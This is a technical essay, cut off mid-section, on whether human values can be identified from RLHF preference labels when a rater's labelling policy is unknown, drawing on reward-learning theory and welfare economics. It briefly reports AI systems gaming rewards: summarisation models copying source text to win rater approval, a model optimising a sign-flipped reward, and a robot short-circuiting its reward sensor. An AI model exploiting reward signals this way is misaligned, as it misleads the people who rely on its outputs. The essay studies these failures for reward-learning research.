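# Identifying human values from feedback when the rater's labelling policy is unknown

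## What labels can and cannot reveal about values

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for good output, and it has become a standard step in turning a language model from a text predictor into an assistant. A human rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a second program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Fitting raises the number for answers that raters pick and lowers it for answers that they pass over. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers.

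Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The question was who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label would be the same whether they cared about the right name, cared about the advice to check, or simply liked the longer reply.

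In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 write four continuations of a text and asked paid raters to choose the best. They built the reward model by giving the language model a new final layer that outputs a number. They then trained the language model to increase its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw. About 5,000 labels were enough to teach a style of writing, but summarisation took 60,000.

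Most language model development still uses reward models for supervision, according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). Some developers instead train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. The method relies on the same kind of assumption about how raters choose, so it has the same problem described here.

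### Values, labelling policy and label distribution

A rater's values are what the rater cares about, represented by a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. The labelling policy is the rule by which the rater turns values, beliefs and a question into a label. It reflects haste, inattention, misread instructions and habits as well as sound judgement. Together, the values and the labelling policy produce the label distribution, which is how often the rater gives each label to each question. A learner observes samples from this distribution and must infer the values from them.

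The summarisation experiment shows how labels can fail to reflect values. OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, and they also preferred a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers, however, thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Their explanation was that raters wanted to work fast and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

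Copying is also an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the trained model's news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 before training. The labels are therefore equally consistent with raters who valued accuracy and used copying as a quick check for it, and with raters who had no interest in accuracy and followed the rule to finish the work quickly. Measuring agreement between researchers and raters does not show which explanation is right. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with the raters on 38 per cent of four-way choices about sentiment and 46 per cent of those about summaries of Reddit posts, where they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time and chance would give 25. The lower agreement with the raters could come from different values, a different labelling policy or both.

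The training algorithm in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models labelling in two separate stages. The first describes what the rater intends, and the second describes outside factors that flip the label, with a probability that varies from case to case.

Separating a rater's values from their labelling policy presupposes that the rater has values before anyone asks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to psychological research in which people construct their preferences while answering, so that the wording or order of questions changes what they prefer. When that happens, there may be no single reward function to recover from the labels. Most of the theory sets this difficulty aside and addresses whether a learner could find the values if they did exist.

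### One label frequency, four raters

To work backwards, the learner needs a formula for the labelling policy. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The model gives the probability of picking A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and the probability climbs towards 100 as A's advantage grows. The Boltzmann-rational model adds a parameter β for how reliably the rater chooses the better option:

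P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and at a very large β the rater almost never errs. The Bradley-Terry model is the case β = 1. Kaufmann and colleagues consider only β ≥ 0, but the formula also works for negative values, which describe a rater who tends to pick the worse answer.

Suppose a rater picks A over B 80 per cent of the time. The odds are four to one, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are about 1.386. The Boltzmann formula fits whenever βΔ equals 1.386, where Δ is how much more the rater values A than B and β is how reliably the rater picks the answer they value more. Many pairs of β and Δ have that product. A rater who values the two answers equally would also pick A 80 per cent of the time if A is longer and a habit of favouring longer answers adds 1.386 to the log-odds.

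| Rater | β | Reward gap Δ | Length habit | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately reliable, larger gap | 1 | 1.386 | 0 | 80% |
| More reliable, smaller gap | 2 | 0.693 | 0 | 80% |
| Reversed | −1 | −1.386 | 0 | 80% |
| Indifferent, favours longer answers | any | 0 | 1.386 | 80% |

The first two raters think A is better, though by different amounts. The third thinks B is better. The fourth does not care.

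Xing (2026) generalizes this example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In his model, the log-odds of a choice equal η + βΔ, where η is a default tendency, such as a taste for a familiar format, Δ is the real difference in value between the answers, and β ≥ 0 is the attention the rater pays to that difference. Label frequencies determine only the sum, not η, β or Δ separately. Xing also shows that any candidate reward function can reproduce every observed choice probability exactly, given some set of defaults. A near-even split may therefore hide a large difference that raters failed to notice, even though the Bradley-Terry model would treat the answers as nearly equal in worth.

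Asking the same rater about more answers does not help much, because the choice frequencies depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. They stay the same if β is 2 instead of 1 and every gap is halved, or if β is −1 and every gap changes sign. A length habit that acts as a fixed bonus for each answer is just as hard to detect, because Bradley-Terry can fit it perfectly by including the bonus in the reward, as Xing shows. If the preference disappeared when an experimenter paired answers of equal length, that would establish that length drives the choices, but not whether the rater values length or uses it as a shortcut when tired.

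Labels can sometimes show that the assumed formula is wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C must equal those for A over C. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds could not be explained by any assignment of scores to models, significantly more than the 2.5 per cent that sampling noise would produce on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small and may come from pooling many voters and prompts. It also weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. Passing the test would prove little, because all four raters in the table pass it, provided the length habit is a fixed bonus.

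A set of questions with known true gaps would let a learner separate β from the gap. Xing had such questions in data that Tavares and colleagues collected from 25 people, who judged which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, he could estimate each person's β from their choices. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that β is not identifiable in RLHF without calibration against a known reward. Such calibration is unavailable for most questions of value because nobody knows the true reward.

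### Identifiability and shortage of labels

A quantity is identifiable, under stated assumptions about the rater, if unlimited data would determine its value, meaning that no two values yield the same label distribution. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of possible values. The reward gap in the example is identifiable if the learner knows that β = 1 and that the rater has no habits. Without those assumptions, it is not identifiable, even though the 80 per cent figure is unchanged.

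Having too few labels is a separate problem. Suppose the 80 per cent comes from 100 labels. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, and if β = 1, that puts the gap between about 0.95 and 1.98. With 10,000 labels the range shrinks to roughly 1.34 to 1.44, but the extra labels don't help determine whether β is 1, 2 or −1.

When raters pay less attention, it takes more labels to learn which of two answers is better. Xing proves that the minimum number needed grows as 1/(βΔ)² when the gap Δ between the answers is small, so halving the rater's attention β quadruples it. At β = 0 no number of labels is enough, and the shortage becomes a failure of identifiability. Identifiability results are also a best case because they assume that the learner sees each pair often enough to know its exact choice probability. In language-model training, the items are typically unique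 pairings of a prompt with a response, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

Adding a different kind of question can make values identifiable when asking more questions of the same kind cannot. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each answer both an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, but they can when combined with data on how likely a single answer is to clear each of two fixed thresholds, assuming rewards follow a normal distribution.

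### When the ambiguity matters

A learner may not need the exact reward function. Several candidates can fit the labels and still recommend the same action, in which case the choice among them is idle. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let f be the data source, treated as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. Let g be the use, a function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the learner wants from it, such as the best behaviour. The data source suffices for the use if, for every pair of reward functions R and R′,

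f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

Here f includes a labelling policy. If that policy is unknown, the condition must hold for every combination of reward function and policy that yields the same labels, which is a much stronger requirement.

Adding the same constant to the rewards of both answers changes neither the labels nor which answer is better. If A and B each gain ten points, the gap between them stays at 1.386. The constant also has no effect on training with a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that the best system under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ the weight of the penalty. Ten extra points multiply every answer's share by the same factor, which cancels when the shares are scaled to sum to one. The constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt.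 It would matter if the scores were put to another use, such as comparing a poem's score with that of a factual answer. *ResponseRank* points out that scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect. When behaviour unfolds over many steps, further changes to the reward are also harmless, and which ones depends on exactly what raters compare.

A mistake about the scale of the reward does no harm if the reward is used only to pick the better answer, but it does affect penalised training. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often and τ is 1, training on the first rater's true gap would raise A to 80 per cent, and training on the second's would raise it to 67 per cent. A learner that assumes β = 1 would raise it to 80 per cent for both, which is the right direction but too far for the second rater. A larger τ would correct this. Developers already set the scale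 partly by convention; Ziegler and colleagues, for example, normalised their rewards to a variance of one. But a single τ cannot correct for a β that differs from question to question.

Reversing the sign fails the test for either use. Training on the third rater's true gap would cut A to 20 per cent, but the learner that assumes β = 1 raises it to 80. A coding error at OpenAI once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model optimised a reversed reward while its text stayed fluent. The instructions had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon produced nothing else. A learner that got β's sign wrong would be optimising the same kind of target. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that fine-tuning a reward model on only 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain also inverted its preferences in seven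 others.

A rater with β = −1 on every question is probably rare, and most likely misread the instructions. Reversal on some questions is more plausible. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Hosking and co-authors in which raters favoured assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without help. When the confident answer is false, such a rater will choose it even if they value truth, and a learner that relies on the formula will infer that they prefer the false answer.

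How much a learner can rule out depends on what it may assume about the labelling policy. If the policy is unrestricted, an impossibility theorem shows that the values cannot be recovered from behaviour. If the learner is given an exact formula for the policy, it can identify much of the reward function, but Skalse and colleagues caution that their results hold only if raters follow the formula, and they leave the case where raters don't to later work. Between those extremes, the first question about any kind of rater is whether the learner must identify the labelling policy or can act well without doing so. If it must but cannot, the next question is what fails. Where a result is favourable, we also need to know what it assumes about raters and whether real raters come close to meeting those assumptions.

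## Raters who might follow any labelling policy

A learner that assumes nothing about how a rater turns values into labels must allow that the rater may be careful, hurried, mistaken about every question, or deliberately picking the worse answer each time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such a learner cannot rule out any reward function, however many labels it has. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not help. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. The result also covers raters, because labelling is a kind of behaviour.

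### Any reward function fits any labels

In their setting a person faces a state and takes an action. For a rater, the state is a question with two answers to compare, and the action is the label. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and action. The planner p is the labelling policy, treated as a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. That behaviour, π, is a complete table of the label the rater would give to every possible question. (Armstrong and Mindermann call π the human's policy, but the labelling policy is p.) A pair (p, R) is compatible with the table if

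p(R) = π,

which means that a rater with values R and labelling policy p would give exactly these labels.

Theorem 1 states that for every table π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π, which proves the claim. The second half of the theorem is that the labels exclude only planners that could not produce π from any reward function. The table holds one label per question, whereas real raters might pick A 80 per cent of the time, but the same proof works if the planner returns frequencies.

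A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's forum version of the argument, asked whether we learn something about a person's values if only a finite number of planner-reward pairs are compatible. The reply was that the planner that ignores its input is compatible with every reward function, so the labels eliminate none of them. The argument already gives the learner the whole table for π, so another reader was wrong to guess that the problem came from failing to observe π completely. A real learner has only a sample of labels and is worse off.

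A learner that works with probabilities has the same difficulty. To update its beliefs about R, it needs to know how likely the labels are under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

This quantity is undefined without a prior P(p) over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be without a further premise.

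Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had found a milder ambiguity. Two reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal in one environment but not in others, and a learner can tell them apart by watching a person who acts optimally in those other environments. If the person's planner is unknown, the ambiguity can remain even after the learner has watched them in every environment.

### Three degenerate explanations

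Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that work for any labels, and call them degenerate. The indifferent planner p_π from the proof returns π for every reward function. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the label in the table and 0 to any other label.

| Pair | What the rater values | How the rater labels |
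|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Gives the labels in π regardless of values |
| (p_g, R_π) | Giving exactly the labels in π | Always picks the highest-scoring label |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Avoiding exactly the labels in π | Always picks the lowest-scoring label |

The first pair is compatible by definition. The second is compatible because the label in π has the highest score on every question, so the greedy planner picks it. The third uses the negative of a planner, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

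Three pairs of values and labelling policy could explain a rater who always picks the longer answer. In the first, the rater has no preferences and picks longer answers anyway. In the second, the rater prefers longer answers and labels accordingly. In the third, the rater prefers shorter answers but makes the wrong choice every time. A developer who believed the second explanation would train a system to write at length, one who believed the third would train it to be terse, and one who believed the first would have no reason to do either.

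A reward model in RLHF scores answers rather than labels, which slightly narrows the possible explanations of a rater's choices. If the greedy planner must pick the answer with the higher score, it cannot account for a rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because no scores produce that cycle. The indifferent planner can, whatever the scores are. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model assumes a softened version of the greedy pair, in which raters sometimes make mistakes but more often pick the answer they value more.

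### The cost of not knowing

A learner that cannot identify the true reward function might still look for behaviour that is acceptable whichever function it is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work. In the paper's model, an agent in each state observes a reward C(r), where r is the true reward and C is a corruption function that may alter it. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C can differ from state to state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

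The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 − r and the corruption function is C⁻(x) = C(1 − x). The observed reward is then C⁻(1 − r) = C(r), exactly as before, so the agent cannot tell the worlds apart and behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the most and the least that any behaviour could earn in the first world, which makes t − m the most that any behaviour could earn in the mirror. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best available behaviour, is

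- M − G in the first world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest possible regret.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and scores one point for each good answer. If it scores 80 in one world, it scores 20 in the mirror world, where its regret is 80 because it could have scored 100. The highest score it can guarantee in both worlds is 50.

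Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to a learner that knows π but not the planner. Whatever the learner does, some reward function compatible with the labels gives it at least half the maximum regret. They also describe the potential regret as near-maximal, which fits a learner that commits to one reward function. If it maximises R and the rater's values are −R, it does as badly as possible. Hedging can reduce the regret to half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with two states, either of which might be the only one that has value. An agent that alternates between them loses half of the attainable value either way, and no behaviour has a better worst case.

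The bound describes the worst case and does not measure how likely that case is. It also depends on allowing every reward function and every corruption function, which removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising for this reason. All their positive results assume that some states are free of corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. The equivalent for raters would be a set of questions whose labels are known to be right and a cap on the number of wrong labels elsewhere.

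### Why simplicity does not help

Learners usually get around results of this kind by favouring simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through a set of points that lie on a line, but a statistician would choose the straight line. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference would identify the right planner and reward function. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

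In every compatible pair, applying p to R produces π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be, because they add almost nothing to that description. For the indifferent planner, a program needs π, an instruction to ignore the input, and a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it needs π, a rule that scores 1 for matching π and 0 otherwise, and a search for the highest score.

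How much "almost nothing" amounts to depends on the programming language. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the operations that turn a compatible pair into each of the three degenerate ones, and let F₄ turn (p, R) into (−p, −R). Writing K for complexity in a language L, Armstrong and Mindermann call L c-reasonable if

K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c

for every pair and every one of the four operations. A reasonable language is one where c is intuitively small.

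In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). The proof applies F₁, F₂ and F₃ to that shortest pair, and each adds at most c bits. If the shortest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 50, none of the three takes more than 10,050.

Proposition 8 concerns the pair that a sensible observer would choose. If (p, R) is compatible, then so is (−p, −R), because the minus signs cancel as before, and the two pairs differ in length by at most c. The rater with β = −1 in the earlier table of four raters is an example. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

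That conclusion is slightly stronger than the proposition. A common way to turn complexity into a prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −K, so a difference of ten bits makes one sign about a thousand times as probable as the other. Both pairs produce the same labels, so this advantage comes only from how the language happens to express each pair. A learner could become very confident about the sign without any evidence from the rater.

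Someone could also object to the measure of simplicity. A measure that counted running time might penalise the greedy planner, which is slow because it has to run π once for every possible action. But with two possible labels the running time only about doubles, a penalty of one bit if the measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as π, so it would not be penalised. Other people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be of similar complexity. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a hybrid could use the indifferent planner on some questions and the greedy one on the rest.

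The choice of language matters more, because one could design a language in which the string "0" encodes the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, a language that made the sensible pair short and the degenerate pairs long would need something like a theory of human error built into it, so choosing that language would supply the missing assumption about raters.

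### The sensible explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the propositions for a c-reasonable language. They argue only informally that ordinary programming languages are c-reasonable, on the grounds that the operations are short to write. Their Conjecture 9 is that the sensible pair is noticeably longer than the shortest compatible pairs. They do not prove it, and they say that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity counts against the right answer. Otherwise, the right answer ties with the degenerate ones, and preferring simplicity still does not single it out.

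Their first argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In an experiment by Ariely and co-authors, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. To separate values from errors, a sensible pair has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs attribute no errors to the person and the anti-greedy pair attributes the same error at every step.

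But π already contains much of this detail, because the table records what people would pay in every situation. The conjecture holds only if the sensible pair contains information that π lacks. As evidence that it does, Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreement about what counts as an error. In one study they cite, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a set of gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing arguments. Choosing one division into values and errors therefore requires settling questions that the behaviour leaves open.

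This shows that there are several sensible pairs, but the conjecture requires every one of them to be complicated, and that does not follow. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one. They describe this as indicative rather than as proof.

### Predicting labels is not enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regards even this version as wide open.

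Christiano writes that the error model, which specifies which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes, "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair". He argues that developers normally judge models of people by how accurately they predict behaviour, but even a perfectly accurate model only lets a system imitate the person. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which behaviour is mistaken, and two models can predict equally well while classifying different parts as mistakes.

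A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters in OpenAI's summarisation experiment would score copied summaries highly. To train a system that wrote the summaries the researchers thought better, someone would have to decide that the raters' preference for copying was a mistake, and predicting the raters more accurately would not settle that question.

Researchers mostly use simple error models, such as the Boltzmann-rational model. Christiano accepts that these work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks that describing how people depart from rationally pursuing their goals is unlikely to be easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also allows that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well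 defined.

A commenter on his post suggested getting round the problem by having the system protect a person's ability to act for themselves when their preference is uncertain, instead of maximising a guess. This would reduce the harm from a wrong guess, but the system would still need to recognise when its guess was uncertain, and a mistaken error model can produce confident answers.

### The same problem in economics

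Economists have long inferred well-being from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that rationality is not enough, because well-being can depend on the options a person had as well as on the one they took. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Write u(x | S) for the utility of getting x from a set of options S. Her choices are consistent with

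u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

She takes the cake whenever she can, but she would be better off if death were unavoidable. Asking whether she would like the cake removed does not help. The question gives her a way to avoid death, and she prefers to have no way of avoiding it.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that any pattern of choices is consistent with any situation being the one that makes the person happiest. Choices reveal only how a person ranks the options within a situation, so adding a constant to the utility of every option in one situation changes no choices but can make that situation the best one to face.

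To rule this out, economists normally assume that an outcome is worth the same whichever set it is chosen from. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often reasonable, and that common sense is enough to settle the cake example. But they also describe a person who always shares money when she has the chance. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if the chance never arose. Her choices are the same in both cases.

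A rater also chooses from a set of answers, whereas the trained system later gives its user a single answer. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* calls the general difficulty the Non-Comparability Problem. When choosing brings guilt, pride or mental effort, a choice that someone makes for themselves differs from one that another person makes for them. Kőszegi and Rabin get their result by assuming a rational person whose values depend on the available options, while Armstrong and Mindermann get theirs by letting the planner, the rule that turns values into behaviour, vary. A learner that assumed perfect rationality would avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem but still face Kőszegi and Rabin's.

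### Normative assumptions

The learner lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation, but that let the learner prefer some compatible pairs of planner and reward function to others. Bradley-Terry with β = 1 is a very strong normative assumption. A much weaker one, that a rater picks the better answer more often than not, is enough to exclude the reversed planner, including in models of crowds of raters. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and a lot of data will be enough. They mention one early attempt, by Shah and co-authors, to learn the planner from data after starting it close to noisy rationality.

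Asking raters what they value does not remove the need for such assumptions. The policy π covers everything a person would do, including what they would say, so a rater's explanation is more behaviour produced by the planner. Treating that explanation as honest and well informed is an assumption about the planner. Comparing what raters choose with what they say they approve of could expose a bias that affects only one of the two, provided the learner knows which one it affects.

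Brain data is different because two people with identical behaviour could have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call.

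An observer who could read Alice's code would know which of two versions of her algorithm was running. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer would also have to assume that a variable named "P_win" represents a chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no names. This link between signals and meanings is the normative assumption in the example.

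The proof of Theorem 1 extends to this kind of evidence. It uses only a planner that ignores its input. Such a planner could return a rater's labels and brain scans together, so every reward function would be compatible with both. Armstrong's forum post gives a case where the observer knows an agent's entire algorithm. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button. The same algorithm fits three descriptions of what happened. The outsider may have overridden the agent's wish to press the first button, freed the agent to press the second as it always wanted, or changed what the agent enjoys.

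People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Tan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer someone's goal even from actions that fail. They built a system to do the same, which models the person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute the human ability to assumptions that people share but did not learn from observation. This agreement is useful for a learner meant to match ordinary human judgement, but it does not show that the shared assumptions are correct.

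People can also judge their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to state which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. A similar procedure could let raters correct labels that conflict with their own standards. Learning from these corrections would require assuming that revised labels reflect a rater's values better than the original ones. This is plausible when the original label was a slip, but less so when the rater is trying to look consistent.

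### Inferring mistakes and values together

Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) proposes a method for learning from choices even when people make mistakes. It begins where a person's preferences are obvious. The researcher observes bets that reveal what the person believes, compares those beliefs with the facts, and then writes down a theory of the mistake that also applies where preferences are less obvious.

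*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives an example with a fair coin. Before any flips, a woman prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she takes the second bet, which is worth $2.50 less on average. After three tails, she makes the matching mistake in the other direction. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

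Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She expects tails, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting oranges. After three tails, she makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges better than apples. A researcher who assumed she knew that past flips don't affect the next one could not have drawn that conclusion from the same choices.

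The method could work for some labels. If a rater picks a confident answer that contains a false claim, a researcher could offer them a small bet on whether the claim is true. If the rater bets that it is, they probably made a factual mistake, and the label is compatible with valuing truth. If they bet against it, they picked the answer for some other reason. This assumes that money is worth the same to the rater whether or not the claim is true, which is hard to doubt in most cases. Theorem 1 still applies, since one could insist that the rater enjoys betting on false claims, but few people would find that convincing.

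Even when we know that someone made a mistake, we may not know what they value. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice reflects what is best for her. Or she may have known beforehand what was best for her but been unable to hold to it under pressure, in which case her earlier choice does. The same difficulty arises when a rater asks for blunt criticism and then prefers the flattering review. Kőszegi and Rabin advise looking for other behaviour that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

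## Raters whose errors follow a known formula

A learner that knows the exact formula behind a rater's mistakes can recover almost the whole reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved this for raters who follow the Boltzmann-rational model and identified exactly what the learner cannot recover. The result depends heavily on knowing the formula. A learner that knows only that raters choose better options more often can still rank the options, but it may not learn how much better one is than another, which matters for some decisions.

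Their raters compare courses of behaviour, such as two videos of a robot at work. At each step the robot is in a state s, takes an action a and ends up in a state s′, which may be partly a matter of chance. The reward function gives the step a number R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour from a starting state onwards, and a fragment is any finite piece of behaviour. The return G of either one is the sum of its rewards,

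G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ that of the next, and so on. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A rater who sees courses X and Y picks X with probability

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(X) − G(Y)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with the difference in return as the reward gap. It also applies to a language model's answer, which can be treated as a one-step trajectory.

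### What logistic comparisons determine

Theorem 3.8 concerns raters who compare any two fragments that can occur. Two reward functions R and R′ then produce the same labels only if R(s, a, s′) = R′(s, a, s′) for every step that can happen. To prove it, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with a fragment that contains no steps and so has a return of zero. If the rater picks the step with probability P, its reward is

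R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, a rater who picks the step 73 per cent of the time must give it a reward of 1. This procedure determines the reward of every step except those that cannot happen. A robot never walks through a wall, for example, so any reward for doing so fits the labels. Masking means changing the rewards of only a chosen set of steps.

Few raters could say whether they prefer one step of behaviour to nothing at all. If they instead compared only clips of equal length, all cut from before the task ended, adding the same number to the reward of every step would not change any label. That number can matter a great deal, because a robot that earns a point per step has a reason to delay finishing the task, while one that loses a point per step has a reason to hurry. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on clip length to later work.

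Theorem 3.9 concerns raters who compare only complete trajectories. The labels now leave two things open, and one of them is potential shaping. This changes the reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state and is zero wherever the task ends.

Suppose a delivery robot goes from a depot to a hall and then to a customer, where the task ends. Entering the hall earns 0, delivering earns 10 and γ is 0.9, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If we then give the hall a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0, entering the hall earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and delivering earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, because the potential adds 4.5 when the robot enters the hall and subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it leaves. A rater who judges whole deliveries would therefore give the same labels under either reward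 function, but a rater who judges the step into the hall separately would not, because that step is worth 0 under the first and 4.5 under the second.

The potential of the starting state does not cancel, so it lowers the return of every trajectory from that state by the same amount. In Theorem 3.9, all starting states must have the same potential, k, because the raters also compare trajectories with different starts, and any difference in potential would affect their labels.

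The labels also don't determine the rewards of steps that no trajectory reaches. For example, the robot's building might have a locked cellar. The robot could in principle move around in it, but no route from the depot leads there, so no rater ever judges what happens in it.

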